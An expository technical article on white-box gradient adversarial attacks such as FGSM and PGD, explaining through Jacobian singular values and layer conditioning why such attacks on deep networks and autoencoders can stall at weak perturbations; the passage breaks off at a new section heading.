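# Why gradient attacks on deep networks can stop at weak perturbations: loss gradients and ill-conditioned layers

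## White-box attacks and the matrices that govern them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the classic case, a change too faint for a person to notice makes an image classifier mislabel a photograph it had labeled correctly. Researchers build such inputs to study what an attacker could do and to measure how badly a model can fail. The most direct method is the white-box gradient attack, which requires access to the model's weights. The attacker uses them to compute the gradient, which describes how the model's error changes with each number in the input, and then changes the input in the direction that increases the error.

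A known weakness of the method is that the search can stop at a change that does little damage even though a far worse change of the same size exists. A tester who trusts the result will then overestimate the model's robustness. Whether this happens depends largely on how the layers of a deep network transform the gradient as it passes back from the output to the input.

Random testing cannot replace such a search. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but someone who looks for it deliberately may find it at once.

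### The attack as a maximisation

Let $x$ be the input, $f$ the network and $L$ a loss, meaning a number that grows with the damage. For a classifier the usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ whose size may not exceed a perturbation budget $c$, and looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le c} L(f(x+\delta),\,y).$$

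The norm $\|\cdot\|$ defines the size of a perturbation. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, the budget caps the change to each coordinate separately, so $c = 8/255$ lets every pixel of an image move by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Under the $L_2$ norm, the budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so a big change to one pixel leaves less for the others. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real attackers poorly, but the budgets make the problem exact. Carlini and colleagues also point out that the maximum is usually impossible to compute for a realistic network, so every practical attack approximates it.

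For a linear model with score $w^\top x$ and an $L_\infty$ budget of $c$, the perturbation that raises the score most is exactly $\delta = c\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which moves each coordinate by $c$ in the direction of its weight's sign. With $n$ coordinates and weights of average magnitude $m$, the score rises by $cmn$, so the effect grows with the number of coordinates even when $c$ is fixed. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, applied this rule to a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. For deep networks, they proposed the same step with the loss gradient in place of $w$, now known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). This method treats the loss as linear across the whole budget, although a deep network's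 loss is not linear.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repairs this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each. (It climbs the loss; the name comes from describing the same thing as descent on the negative loss.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool for this maximisation. A run begins at a random point inside the budget around $x$. The attacker passes this point forward through the network to get the loss, then backpropagates to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A step of size $\alpha$ follows:

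$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t),y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns any point that has left the budget to the nearest point inside it, and the cycle repeats. In the $L_\infty$ norm, this means clipping each coordinate of the perturbation to lie between $-c$ and $c$. In the $L_2$ norm, it means shrinking a perturbation longer than $c$ to length $c$ without changing its direction. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2022) uses typical settings, with a budget of 8 brightness levels, a step size of 2 levels, and 20 iterations. Each pixel can move a total of 40 levels, which is more than twice its permitted range of 16, so when such a run ends at a poor point, the cause is not simply a limit on how far the pixels could move.

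The sign function in the formula discards the gradient's magnitude and keeps only the sign of each coordinate, so a gradient of $10^{-6}$ moves a pixel exactly as far as a gradient of 10. This makes the update scale-invariant. The $L_2$ version that Gupta and Ajanthan describe uses the raw gradient instead, so its steps depend on the magnitude. At a step size of 1, twenty steps along gradients of length $10^{-6}$ cover at most $2\times10^{-5}$, which is negligible for most budgets. Many implementations avoid this by dividing the gradient by its length first.

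Adam, an optimiser in wide use for training networks, sits between the two. For each coordinate it keeps a running average $\hat m$ of recent gradients and a running average $\hat v$ of their squares, and moves the coordinate by

$$\alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}.$$

If a coordinate's gradient stays at $g$, the fraction in Adam's update is $g/(|g|+\epsilon)$. This is close to the sign of $g$ when $|g|$ is much larger than $\epsilon$, so the step then barely depends on the gradient's scale. With the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, a steady gradient of $10^{-6}$ gives 99% of a full step, one of $10^{-8}$ gives half, and one of $10^{-10}$ gives about 1%. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the numerator averages towards zero and the step shrinks, whatever the gradient's scale.

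### One perturbation per input, or one for all

The perturbations so far are sample-specific, because the attacker solves the maximisation separately for each input. A universal perturbation is a single $\delta$ that the attacker adds to every input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed such perturbations from 10,000 photographs. They went through the images in turn. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change an image's label, they added the smallest extra perturbation that changed it and projected the sum back into the budget. They then tested the results on 50,000 images not used in the computation. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 10 (the largest pixel value in an average image was about 250), the perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of these images, depending on which of six networks they attacked.

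Plain gradient ascent can also find a universal perturbation if the loss is summed over a batch of inputs. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues, 2025) does this with Adam, clipping the shared perturbation after every step. At equal budget, the best universal perturbation cannot do more average damage than the best sample-specific ones, because a sample-specific attack could use the shared perturbation for every input. So even if a universal perturbation does little damage, sample-specific ones may do much more.

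### What a failed attack proves

PGD returns one point inside the budget, and the loss there is a lower bound on the maximum loss within the budget. A high loss shows that the model is vulnerable. A low loss means either that no damaging perturbation exists or that the search missed it, and the loss alone doesn't show which. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe this as an asymmetry, since breaking a defence takes one working attack while defending a claim of robustness requires showing that no attack can work.

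Restarting PGD from many random points helps only somewhat. Mądry and colleagues ran it from $10^5$ starting points around each of five images from standard test sets. The final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers, which they took as evidence that better maxima are hard to reach by gradients. They added that this does not rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss. Agreement among runs of one method is weak evidence that no higher maxima exist when every run depends on the same gradients. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compares PGD with an attack of a different design on a digit classifier that had undergone adversarial training (training on attacked inputs). The classifier's accuracy was more than 22 percentage points lower under the other attack than under PGD.

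Gradient masking is apparent robustness that arises because the attack's gradients are uninformative rather than because damaging inputs are absent. Carlini and colleagues stress that masking can make the optimiser fail without removing any adversarial perturbations. It has led published evaluations to overstate robustness, including those of seven of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined. Masking can also be unintentional, because numerical instability or a very long chain of computation can make gradients uninformative even in a network with no defence.

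### What a matrix does to inputs and gradients

To see how a layer can weaken a gradient, take the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. Entry $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. For a small change $\delta$, the output changes by approximately $J\delta$. For a linear layer this is exact and the Jacobian is just the weight matrix. Consider a layer with two inputs, two outputs and the matrix

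$$W = \mathrm{diag}(10,\ 0.01) = \begin{pmatrix}10 & 0\\ 0 & 0.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

$W$ maps the unit input $(1,0)$ to $(10,0)$ and the unit input $(0,1)$ to $(0,\,0.01)$. The factors 10 and 0.01 are the singular values of $W$, the amounts by which a matrix stretches or shrinks its principal input directions. These directions are always at right angles to one another, but in a general matrix they need not line up with the axes. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, here 1,000, and a layer is ill-conditioned when its condition number is very large. If the smallest singular value is zero, the condition number is infinite and some changes to the input have no effect on the layer's output.

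Suppose an attacker wants to move this layer's output as far as possible with an $L_2$ budget of 0.1. Changing only the first input by 0.1 moves the output by 1, while changing only the second by 0.1 moves it by 0.001. The second change is a weak perturbation because it stays within the budget but moves the output only a thousandth as far as the attacker could.

Gradients are propagated backward through the layer by multiplying by the transpose $W^\top$. If the loss has gradient $(0,1)$ with respect to the layer's outputs, its gradient with respect to the inputs is $(0,\,0.01)$, which has the same direction and a hundredth of the length. If the gradient at the outputs is instead $(0.6,\,0.8)$, the gradient at the inputs is $(6,\,0.008)$. Its length has grown sixfold, and its angle from the first axis has fallen from 53 degrees to less than a tenth of a degree, so a raw-gradient step barely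 changes the second input. A sign step turns the same vector into $(1,1)$ and changes both inputs equally. If the loss is linear, the raw gradient is the best direction under an $L_2$ budget and the sign vector is the best under an $L_\infty$ budget.

The condition number measures how unevenly a matrix scales different directions, not how much it scales them overall. The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1000, 1)$ also has condition number 1,000 but shrinks nothing, whereas $\mathrm{diag}(0.01, 0.01)$ has the ideal condition number of 1 and shrinks every gradient a hundredfold. When $W$ shrinks a gradient along the second axis, the small value is correct, because moving the second input changes this layer's output very little. A small gradient can hide a damaging perturbation only if some further condition holds, for instance that the Jacobian is quite different a short distance away.

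The local Lipschitz constant captures that last possibility. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change over a stated region around an input. *LipBaB* (2021), a paper on computing the constant, equates it with the largest norm of the Jacobian in the region, which in the $L_2$ norm is the largest singular value. For the matrix $W$ it is 10 everywhere, but in a network with bends it depends on the region. The most common source of such bends is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Its derivative is undefined at the bend, but *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) extends the relation to such functions by using the Jacobians at nearby points.

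A single ReLU shows that the gradient can be zero at a point while the local Lipschitz constant over a region around it is not. At the input $-1$ the derivative is 0, so a gradient attack that starts there does not move. With a budget of 3, the input could reach 2, where the output is 2 instead of 0. The local Lipschitz constant over the whole interval from $-4$ to 2 is 1. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) measures only from the fixed starting input, which here gives a largest ratio of $2/3$, an output change of 2 for an input change of 3. A uniformly random start lands on the positive side one time in three, and from there following the gradient leads to the maximum. PGD uses a random start for this reason, and it works well in one dimension.

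### Attacking an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a compact internal representation. An encoder $\phi$ maps the input $x$ to this latent representation, and a decoder $\psi$ maps it back to a reconstruction $\psi(\phi(x))$. The latent representation normally has fewer dimensions than the input, so a small change to the input in some directions leaves the latent representation unchanged to first order. The encoder's Jacobian then has an infinite condition number regardless of training. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a probability distribution over latent representations, and the decoder takes a sample from it.

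An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label. An autoencoder has no label, so the attacker tries to spoil the whole reconstruction. An output attack maximises the output distortion $\Delta(\psi(\phi(x+\delta)),\,\psi(\phi(x)))$, where $\Delta$ is a distance such as the $L_2$ distance between two images. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version for VAEs called the maximum damage attack. A latent attack maximises $\Delta(\phi(x+\delta),\,\phi(x))$ and does not use the decoder. *Adversarial Robustness of VAEs across Intersectional Subgroups* (2024) uses this form because a displaced latent representation is expected to yield a worse reconstruction. It often does, but if the decoder behaved like $\mathrm{diag}(10, 0.01)$, a latent attack could push a long way along the second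 axis and leave the image almost unchanged.

In both objectives, the distance is at its minimum, zero, when $\delta = 0$. For a deterministic autoencoder, the gradient of the squared distance is also zero there, so the attacker has to add some noise to get a nonzero gradient. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues start from a perturbation of small random values.

The first attacks on autoencoders were targeted: they tried to make the network reconstruct a particular other image. In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) found that optimising the output directly only blurred the reconstruction, whereas matching the target's latent representation worked. Even then, bringing the reconstruction closer to the target required a roughly proportional increase in the change to the input. They found the same relation in classifiers when they plotted a logit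 transform of the wrong class's probability, which undoes the squashing of scores into the range from 0 to 1. Without the transform, the probability jumped suddenly as the perturbation grew.

An attack on an autoencoder has no definite point of success or failure because, as Camuto and colleagues note for VAEs, a reconstruction has no equivalent of a change in label. When an attack on a classifier gets stuck, the label stays the same, which may prompt someone to try harder. A stuck autoencoder attack still produces some distortion, and someone who sees a value of 12 can't tell from it whether the true maximum is 13 or 130.

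## How the loss gradient passes back through the layers

In a deep network, backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a transposed matrix at each layer, so the gradient that reaches the input depends on all of these matrices as well as on the loss.

### A product of Jacobians

Number the layers from 1 to $K$. Layer $k$ turns $h_{k-1}$ into $h_k$, where $h_0=x$ is the input and $h_K=f(x)$ the output, and $J_k$ is the layer's Jacobian at the current input. A small change $\delta$ to the input changes the output of layer 1 by about $J_1\delta$, the output of layer 2 by about $J_2J_1\delta$, and the output of the whole network by about $J\delta$, with $J=J_K\cdots J_2J_1$. Let $e$ be the error signal, meaning the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. The loss then changes by about $e^\top J\delta$, so its gradient with respect to the input is

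$$\nabla_x L = J^\top e = J_1^\top J_2^\top\cdots J_K^\top e.$$

Backpropagation evaluates this product from the right. It multiplies $e$ by $J_K^\top$, multiplies the result by $J_{K-1}^\top$, and continues down to $J_1^\top$. Each multiplication gives the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's input.

Gupta and Ajanthan use this factorisation to separate two ways in which an input gradient can vanish. The error signal $e$ may already be close to zero, or the Jacobian may shrink it during backpropagation. With softmax and cross-entropy, $e$ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector that has a 1 at the correct label and 0 elsewhere, so it nearly vanishes when the classifier gives the correct label a probability close to 1. For an autoencoder and a squared $L_2$ distance, $e$ is twice the difference between the perturbed and the clean reconstruction. This difference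 grows as the attack succeeds, so once the attack has made some progress, the Jacobian is the more likely cause of a vanishing gradient.

A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_k$, adds a constant vector, and applies an activation function to each entry of the result. Its Jacobian is $D_kW_k$, where the diagonal matrix $D_k$ holds the slopes of the activation functions. The weights stay fixed during an attack, but the slopes depend on the input, so $J$ can change at each step of the attack.

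### What one small singular value removes

The singular value decomposition writes a layer's Jacobian as $\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. The unit vectors $v_i$ are its principal input directions, and the unit vectors $u_i$ are the matching output directions, also at right angles to one another. In the forward direction, the layer turns $v_i$ into $\sigma_iu_i$. In the backward direction,

$$J_k^\top e=\sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i^\top e)\,v_i .$$

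The layer therefore splits the error signal into components along the $u_i$, multiplies each by the corresponding singular value, and reassembles them along the $v_i$. If $\sigma_3=10^{-6}$, the component along $u_3$ practically disappears, but this does not affect the others. The whole error signal practically disappears only if almost all of it lies along directions with tiny singular values. For an error signal in a random direction, the layer multiplies the expected squared length by the average of the $\sigma_i^2$, which one tiny value among a thousand hardly changes.

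A made-up network of three linear layers shows both outcomes. Let

$$J_1=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad J_2=\begin{pmatrix}1.001&0.999\\0.999&1.001\end{pmatrix},\quad J_3=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

All entries of $J_2$ are close to 1, but its singular values are 2 along the direction $(1,1)$ and 0.002 along $(1,-1)$. The table shows two error signals of equal length as they pass back through the network.

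| Position in the backward pass | First error signal | Second error signal |
|---|---|---|
| Network output | $(2,\,1)$ | $(2,\,-1)$ |
| After layer 3 | $(1,\,1)$ | $(1,\,-1)$ |
| After layer 2 | $(2,\,2)$ | $(0.002,\,-0.002)$ |
| After layer 1 (input gradient) | $(6,\,4)$ | $(0.006,\,-0.004)$ |

The first input gradient is a thousand times longer than the second, and layer 2 accounts for the whole difference.

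The layer erases nearly all of an error signal only when the signal lies almost exactly along the weak direction. Adding 1% of the first error signal to the second gives $(2.02,\,-0.99)$, and the input gradient becomes $(0.066,\,0.036)$. The added 1% contributes ten times as much to this gradient as the original second signal does. As in the earlier example with the matrix $W$, the gradient has mostly turned towards the direction that the layer passes well.

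The three layers have condition numbers of 1.5, 1,000 and 2, whose product is 3,000, but the condition number of the whole chain is only about 1,350. For square layers without zero singular values, the product is an upper limit, and the chain's condition number depends on how the directions of neighbouring layers line up. It can be far lower than the product. For example, the matrices $\mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.01)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.01,\,10)$ each have condition number 1,000, but their product is $\mathrm{diag}(0.1,\,0.1)$, which has condition number 1. The condition numbers of individual layers are therefore a warning sign, but they don't measure what happens to the gradient.

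### How depth compounds the effect

When the directions line up, mild unevenness in each layer becomes severe with depth. Suppose each of 50 layers has the Jacobian $\mathrm{diag}(1.1,\,0.9)$, with a condition number of 1.22. The product stretches the first direction 117-fold and shrinks the second to 0.005 of its length, a ratio of about 23,000. Such perfect alignment is artificial. Layers whose directions are unrelated are usually modeled with products of independent random matrices. These products also describe many networks before training, when the weights are still random.

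In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) multiplied random 1,000 by 1,000 Gaussian matrices, each scaled to preserve a vector's squared length on average. As they added matrices, most singular values of the product became vanishingly small and a few became very large. The few large values keep the average squared length the same, but an error signal that lies mostly in the directions with small singular values still loses most of its length.

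How much does such a product stretch one particular vector? Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, answer this for ReLU networks with random weights. They prove that the slopes in the matrices $D_k$ behave like independent coin flips, each 0 or 1 with probability one half. For $K$ layers of equal width $n$, with Gaussian weights scaled to make up for the half of the units that are off, the logarithm of the squared stretch factor is approximately normal, with

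$$\text{mean } -\tfrac{\beta}{2},\qquad \text{variance } \beta,\qquad \beta=\frac{5K}{n}.$$

The spread of stretch factors depends on the ratio of depth to width. With 100 layers of width 1,000, $\beta$ is 0.5, and 95% of stretch factors lie between about 0.44 and 1.8. With 100 layers of width 100, $\beta$ is 5. The squared stretch factor still averages 1, but the median stretch factor falls to 0.29, and the 95% range runs from 0.03 to 2.6.

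The theorem applies to a vector passed forward through the Jacobian. Transposing the Jacobian reverses the order of its factors but leaves them random in the same way, so an error signal independent of the weights should behave about the same when passed backward. In a real attack, however, the error signal depends on the weights because it is computed from the network's output. Hanin and Nica also consider only one fixed vector at a time and do not determine the full set of singular values.

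In *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017) computed the full set of singular values for very wide networks with random weights. If the squared singular values of a single layer average $\chi$, those of $K$ layers together average $\chi^K$. With 100 layers, the average is about 0.00003 for $\chi=0.9$, so nearly every gradient vanishes, and nearly 14,000 for $\chi=1.1$. Designers therefore choose initial weights that bring $\chi$ close to 1, but the singular values still spread out. For ReLU networks with Gaussian weights and $\chi=1$, the variance of the squared singular values is $2K$ and the largest is about $2eK$, where $e \approx 2.718$. At 100 layers, the squared singular values average 1, but their variance is 200 and the largest is about 540, so a gradient in the strongest direction grows about 23-fold. At least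 half of the singular values are exactly zero, because about half of the units in the last layer are off.

### Dynamical isometry

Saxe and colleagues called the opposite of this spreading dynamical isometry. In their definition, the product of Jacobians in the backward pass should preserve lengths, up to one overall factor of moderate size, on a subspace with as many dimensions as possible. Pennington and colleagues use a stricter version, requiring every singular value of the network's Jacobian to be close to 1. Every error signal then reaches the input with about the length it had at the output, and any two signals keep the angle between them.

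A linear network with orthogonal weight matrices meets the strict version exactly, because the product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal and all its singular values are 1. Deep ReLU networks cannot meet it, whether their initial weights are Gaussian or orthogonal. Networks with S-shaped activations such as tanh can meet it if the weights are orthogonal and small enough to keep nearly all units in the range where the activation is nearly linear with slope 1. For a simplified tanh made of straight segments, Pennington and colleagues put the necessary share of such units at about $1-1/K$ for $K$ layers, or 99% for 100 layers.

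They also trained 200-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. All started with $\chi=1$, where gradients neither vanish nor explode on average, so average gradient size could not explain differences in learning speed. The tanh networks closest to isometry learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. The ranking was the same for all four optimisers they tried, including Adam, which largely cancels the overall scale of a gradient. This suggests uneven scaling caused the slower learning. However, the evidence is about training, which uses gradients with respect to the weights. Gupta and Ajanthan argue by analogy that a Jacobian close to isometry should help gradient attacks too.

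The analogy has limits. Saxe and colleagues found only a modest effect on learning speed at depths of around six layers, and PGD routinely breaks ordinary ReLU classifiers, though none are strictly isometric. Pennington and colleagues left out skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are now common in deep networks. If the layer alone has Jacobian $A$, the skip connection makes it $I+A$, so an error signal that $A^\top$ would erase passes back unchanged. Results for plain chains of layers therefore probably overstate the damage in networks with skip connections.

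### Where small singular values come from

The shape of the layers is one source. Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs:

$$J_k=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A layer that drops the third of three coordinates has an infinite condition number, like an autoencoder's encoder. Its transposed Jacobian $J_k^\top$ turns an error signal $(a,b)$ into $(a,b,0)$, which has the same length, so this kind of infinite condition number does not weaken any gradient. The backward pass loses components at layers that *increase* the dimension, such as those of a decoder. For example, if a layer's Jacobian is $J_k^\top$, the backward pass multiplies by $J_k$ and turns an error signal $(a,b,c)$ into $(a,b)$.

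An autoencoder that compresses 64 by 64 colour images to 128 numbers has 12,288 output coordinates, but $J$ has at most 128 nonzero singular values. Backpropagation through the decoder keeps the error signal only in the corresponding output directions and discards it in all other output directions. This does not make a small attack step less effective, because small changes to the latent representation cannot move the reconstruction in the discarded directions.

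Saturated activations, whose slopes are close to zero, also shrink the gradient. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero but about 0.01 at an input of 3 and 0.0002 at an input of 5. The slope of the logistic sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, is never more than 0.25, so across ten layers the slopes alone multiply a gradient by at most a millionth. Larger weights can offset this, but they also push more units into saturation. Saxe and colleagues varied a gain factor on the weights of tanh networks with 100 layers. With the gain below 1, the singular values became extremely small. With the gain above 1, amplification by the weights and damping by the activations together made the singular values very uneven. At a gain of exactly 1, a substantial share of them stayed within a moderate range.

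An inactive ReLU has a slope of zero, so it zeroes a row of its layer's Jacobian. If a layer of 100 units has 60 inactive at some input, at most 40 independent components of the error signal can pass through it. If all 100 are inactive, the input gradient is zero regardless of the other layers. Which units are inactive depends on the input.

Training also adds unevenness, which can be calculated for linear networks with a single hidden layer. The training data define a set of modes, each of which pairs an input direction with an output direction and has a strength $s$. A fully trained network with a wide enough hidden layer has these strengths as its singular values. Saxe and colleagues showed that the time needed to learn a mode is roughly proportional to $1/s$. If two modes have strengths 1 and 0.1 and the network starts with both at 0.001, their formula gives only 0.003 for the weak mode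 when the strong one reaches 0.99. The ratio between the singular values is then about 320, compared with 10 after full training. Training has to run four times as long for the weak mode to get halfway to its target.

If a hidden layer has only $m$ units, the fully trained network keeps the $m$ strongest modes and sets the rest to zero. The review *Neural networks* (2023) describes the same mode-by-mode order for deeper linear networks. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) cites earlier work in which depth itself biases training towards low-rank matrices, which have few nonzero singular values.

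Practical networks are not linear. Saxe and colleagues found similar learning curves in a small tanh network, but warn that their solutions should become less accurate once a network leaves its nearly linear early phase. Pennington and colleagues tracked the singular values of tanh networks during training and found that initial isometry persisted for some time. Gupta and Ajanthan mention a hypothesis that approximate isometry lasts until the end of training, but doubt that it applies to networks with binary weights.

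### Unavoidable rank loss and learned ill-conditioning

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues call ill-conditioning structural when dimension reduction forces it on a network, and learned when training produces it. Structural rank loss gives exact zeros that no choice of weights or input can remove. Learned ill-conditioning usually leaves small but nonzero values, and the same architecture with different weights might not have them. Zeros from inactive ReLUs fit neither description well because they depend on both the input and the weights, and an attack may remove them by moving or starting elsewhere.

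Gupta and Ajanthan multiply a network's logits by a constant to strengthen its gradients, but they concede that this does nothing for directions with a singular value of zero. It increases all nonzero singular values, including small ones, by the same factor, so the spectrum stays as uneven as before.

The evidence that autoencoders learn ill-conditioned layers is limited. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues computed approximate singular values for each layer's weight matrices in seven trained models. The singular values were only mildly uneven in β-VAE and TC-VAE, two VAEs with extra terms in their training loss, and in MAE, an autoencoder that learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. Many layers had near-zero singular values in NVAE, a VAE with a hierarchy of latent layers, and in Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, two models that answer questions about images. In DiffAE, whose decoder generates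 images by gradually removing noise, the ill-conditioning was concentrated in the last layer of the encoder.

These profiles cover the weight matrices but not the activation slopes, which are also part of the Jacobian. They also do not show how neighbouring layers line up. In the two-matrix example above, that alignment determined whether the condition number was a million or 1. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues state that training can drive singular values apart, but they do not derive this. Comparing each model with its own untrained weights would show how much of the unevenness is learned.

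### Random ReLU networks

In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) proved that a single step along the gradient is very likely to find an adversarial example for a ReLU network with random weights, fixed depth and sufficient width. This holds even though half the units in such networks are off and the spectrum spreads with depth.

The argument starts from a linear function $f(x)=w^\top x$ with $d$ inputs and a weight vector $w$ in a random direction. In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so $|f(x)|$ is about $\|w\|\,\|x\|/\sqrt d$. A perturbation of length $|f(x)|/\|w\|$ along the gradient, which is about $1/\sqrt d$ of the input's length, brings the output to zero, and a slightly longer one flips its sign. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $1/\sqrt d$ is about 0.26%.

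The same reasoning works for a nonlinear function if its gradient barely changes over the step. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) showed this for two-layer networks, again with a relative perturbation of about $1/\sqrt d$. An earlier proof by Daniely and Shacham covered deeper networks, but only if each layer was much narrower than the one before. Bartlett and colleagues allow any fixed depth and a wide range of widths. A ReLU network's gradient changes only where units switch on or off, so they write the change in gradient between two nearby inputs as a sum with one term per layer. Each term is the product of the Jacobian of the earlier layers, a matrix marking the units that switched in that layer, and the Jacobian of the later layers. Few units receive an input close enough to zero to switch,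 and the proof shows that every term stays small.

Their weight scaling does not account for inactive units, so $\chi$ is one half and the gradient shrinks with every layer. Adversarial examples remain easy to find as long as the attacker adapts the step size. The output shrinks along with the gradient, and the distance to a sign change in the output depends on the ratio of output to gradient, so uniform shrinkage cancels out.

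The proof of near-linearity has to hold for every perturbation in a ball around the input at once. Bartlett and colleagues therefore cover the ball's image at one layer with a fine grid of points and check them all. The number of points grows exponentially with the dimension of the image. The ball has $d$ dimensions, but after a layer of width 50 its image has at most 50, so they build the grid at the narrowest layer so far, where it needs the fewest points. However, they can prove near-linearity only within a radius proportional to the square root of the smallest width in the network, so a narrow layer also shrinks that radius.

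For a network with two hidden layers, the proof requires the smallest width to exceed a multiple of the 480th power of the logarithm of the largest width, and no real network comes near that. The theorem is good evidence for the mechanism, but it gives little indication of how large a perturbation a network of practical size would need.

The result fails without a limit on depth. Bartlett and colleagues show that if a random network has at least $d^3$ layers and suitable widths, then with probability at least 0.9 its output is nearly the same for all inputs of equal length, so no perturbation flips the sign. Each random ReLU layer reduces the angle between two signals. By the formula they use, inputs that start 90 degrees apart are on average 71 degrees apart after one layer, 60 after two, 53 after three and about 5 after 100.

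The gradient does not show this, because the symmetry that made the output small compared with the gradient holds at any depth. At a typical input of such a network, the gradient still predicts a sign change at a relative distance of about $1/\sqrt d$. There is no sign change at any distance, because the gradient changes direction long before the attacker has covered the predicted distance. In this case depth makes the gradient unreliable without changing its relative size.

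Bartlett and colleagues do not know how sensitivity falls between these two extremes of depth. They also leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training, which matters because attackers normally target trained networks.

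## When small singular values weaken an attack and when they do not

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues link weak attacks on autoencoders to near-zero singular values in the weight matrices, which can shrink the gradient that reaches the input. But a smaller gradient does not by itself make an attack weak. This is easiest to check in a linear network, where linear algebra gives the best perturbation exactly.

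### Power iteration in a linear network

Let the network multiply its input by a matrix $W$, and let the attacker maximise the squared output change $\|W\delta\|^2$ with an $L_2$ budget of $c$. The gradient is $2W^\top W\delta$. A step of size $\alpha$, followed by rescaling to length $c$, gives

$$\delta \leftarrow c\,\frac{\delta+2\alpha W^\top W\delta}{\|\delta+2\alpha W^\top W\delta\|}.$$

We can write $\delta$ as a sum of components $a_i$ along the principal input directions $v_i$. Because $W^\top Wv_i=\sigma_i^2v_i$, the step multiplies each $a_i$ by $1+2\alpha\sigma_i^2$, and the rescaling then multiplies them all by the same factor. The component with the largest singular value therefore grows fastest and eventually dominates. For large $\alpha$ this procedure is power iteration, a standard way to compute the leading singular vector of a matrix. The best perturbations are $cv_1$ and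 $-cv_1$, which move the output by $c\sigma_1$. The search converges to one of them from any start with some component along $v_1$, which a random start practically always has.

The speed depends on the gap between the two largest singular values. With large steps, each iteration multiplies the ratio $a_2/a_1$ by $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2$. The smallest singular value does not appear in this factor, and setting it to $10^{-9}$ or zero only makes its component fade sooner.

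Suppose a matrix takes inputs with 12,288 coordinates, its largest singular value is 10, and nearly all the others are 5. A random direction typically has about 0.9% of its length along $v_1$, the input direction the matrix stretches most. Each large step quadruples that component relative to the rest, and after five steps the output change is 99.6% of the maximum. If the other singular values were 0.01 instead of 5, one step would be enough, even though the condition number would be 500 times higher. Progress towards $v_1$ is slow when the top two singular values are close. If they are 10 and 9.9, a 100-fold increase in the $v_1$ component relative to the second takes about 230 steps. Methods such as conjugate gradients can reduce that number, but they would add little to the output change, because the second direction alone produces 99% of the maximum.

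With small steps, the overall scale matters too. If $\sigma_1$ is 0.01 and $\alpha$ is 1, the leading component grows by only 0.02% per step and takes about 23,000 steps to grow 100-fold. The search is slow because even the largest singular value is small. Dividing the gradient by its length removes the problem.

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proves that the argument carries over to ReLU networks if the budget is too small for any unit to switch on or off within it and the steps are very large. Projected gradient ascent on the distance between clean and perturbed logits is then power iteration on the network's Jacobian. A single gradient step corresponds to one round of power iteration, which is generally not enough to find the leading direction. The paper also reports that, for a seven-layer classifier trained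 on CIFAR-10, adversarial perturbations aligned strongly with the Jacobian's leading singular vectors and less with those that had smaller singular values.

### Singular vectors as universal perturbations

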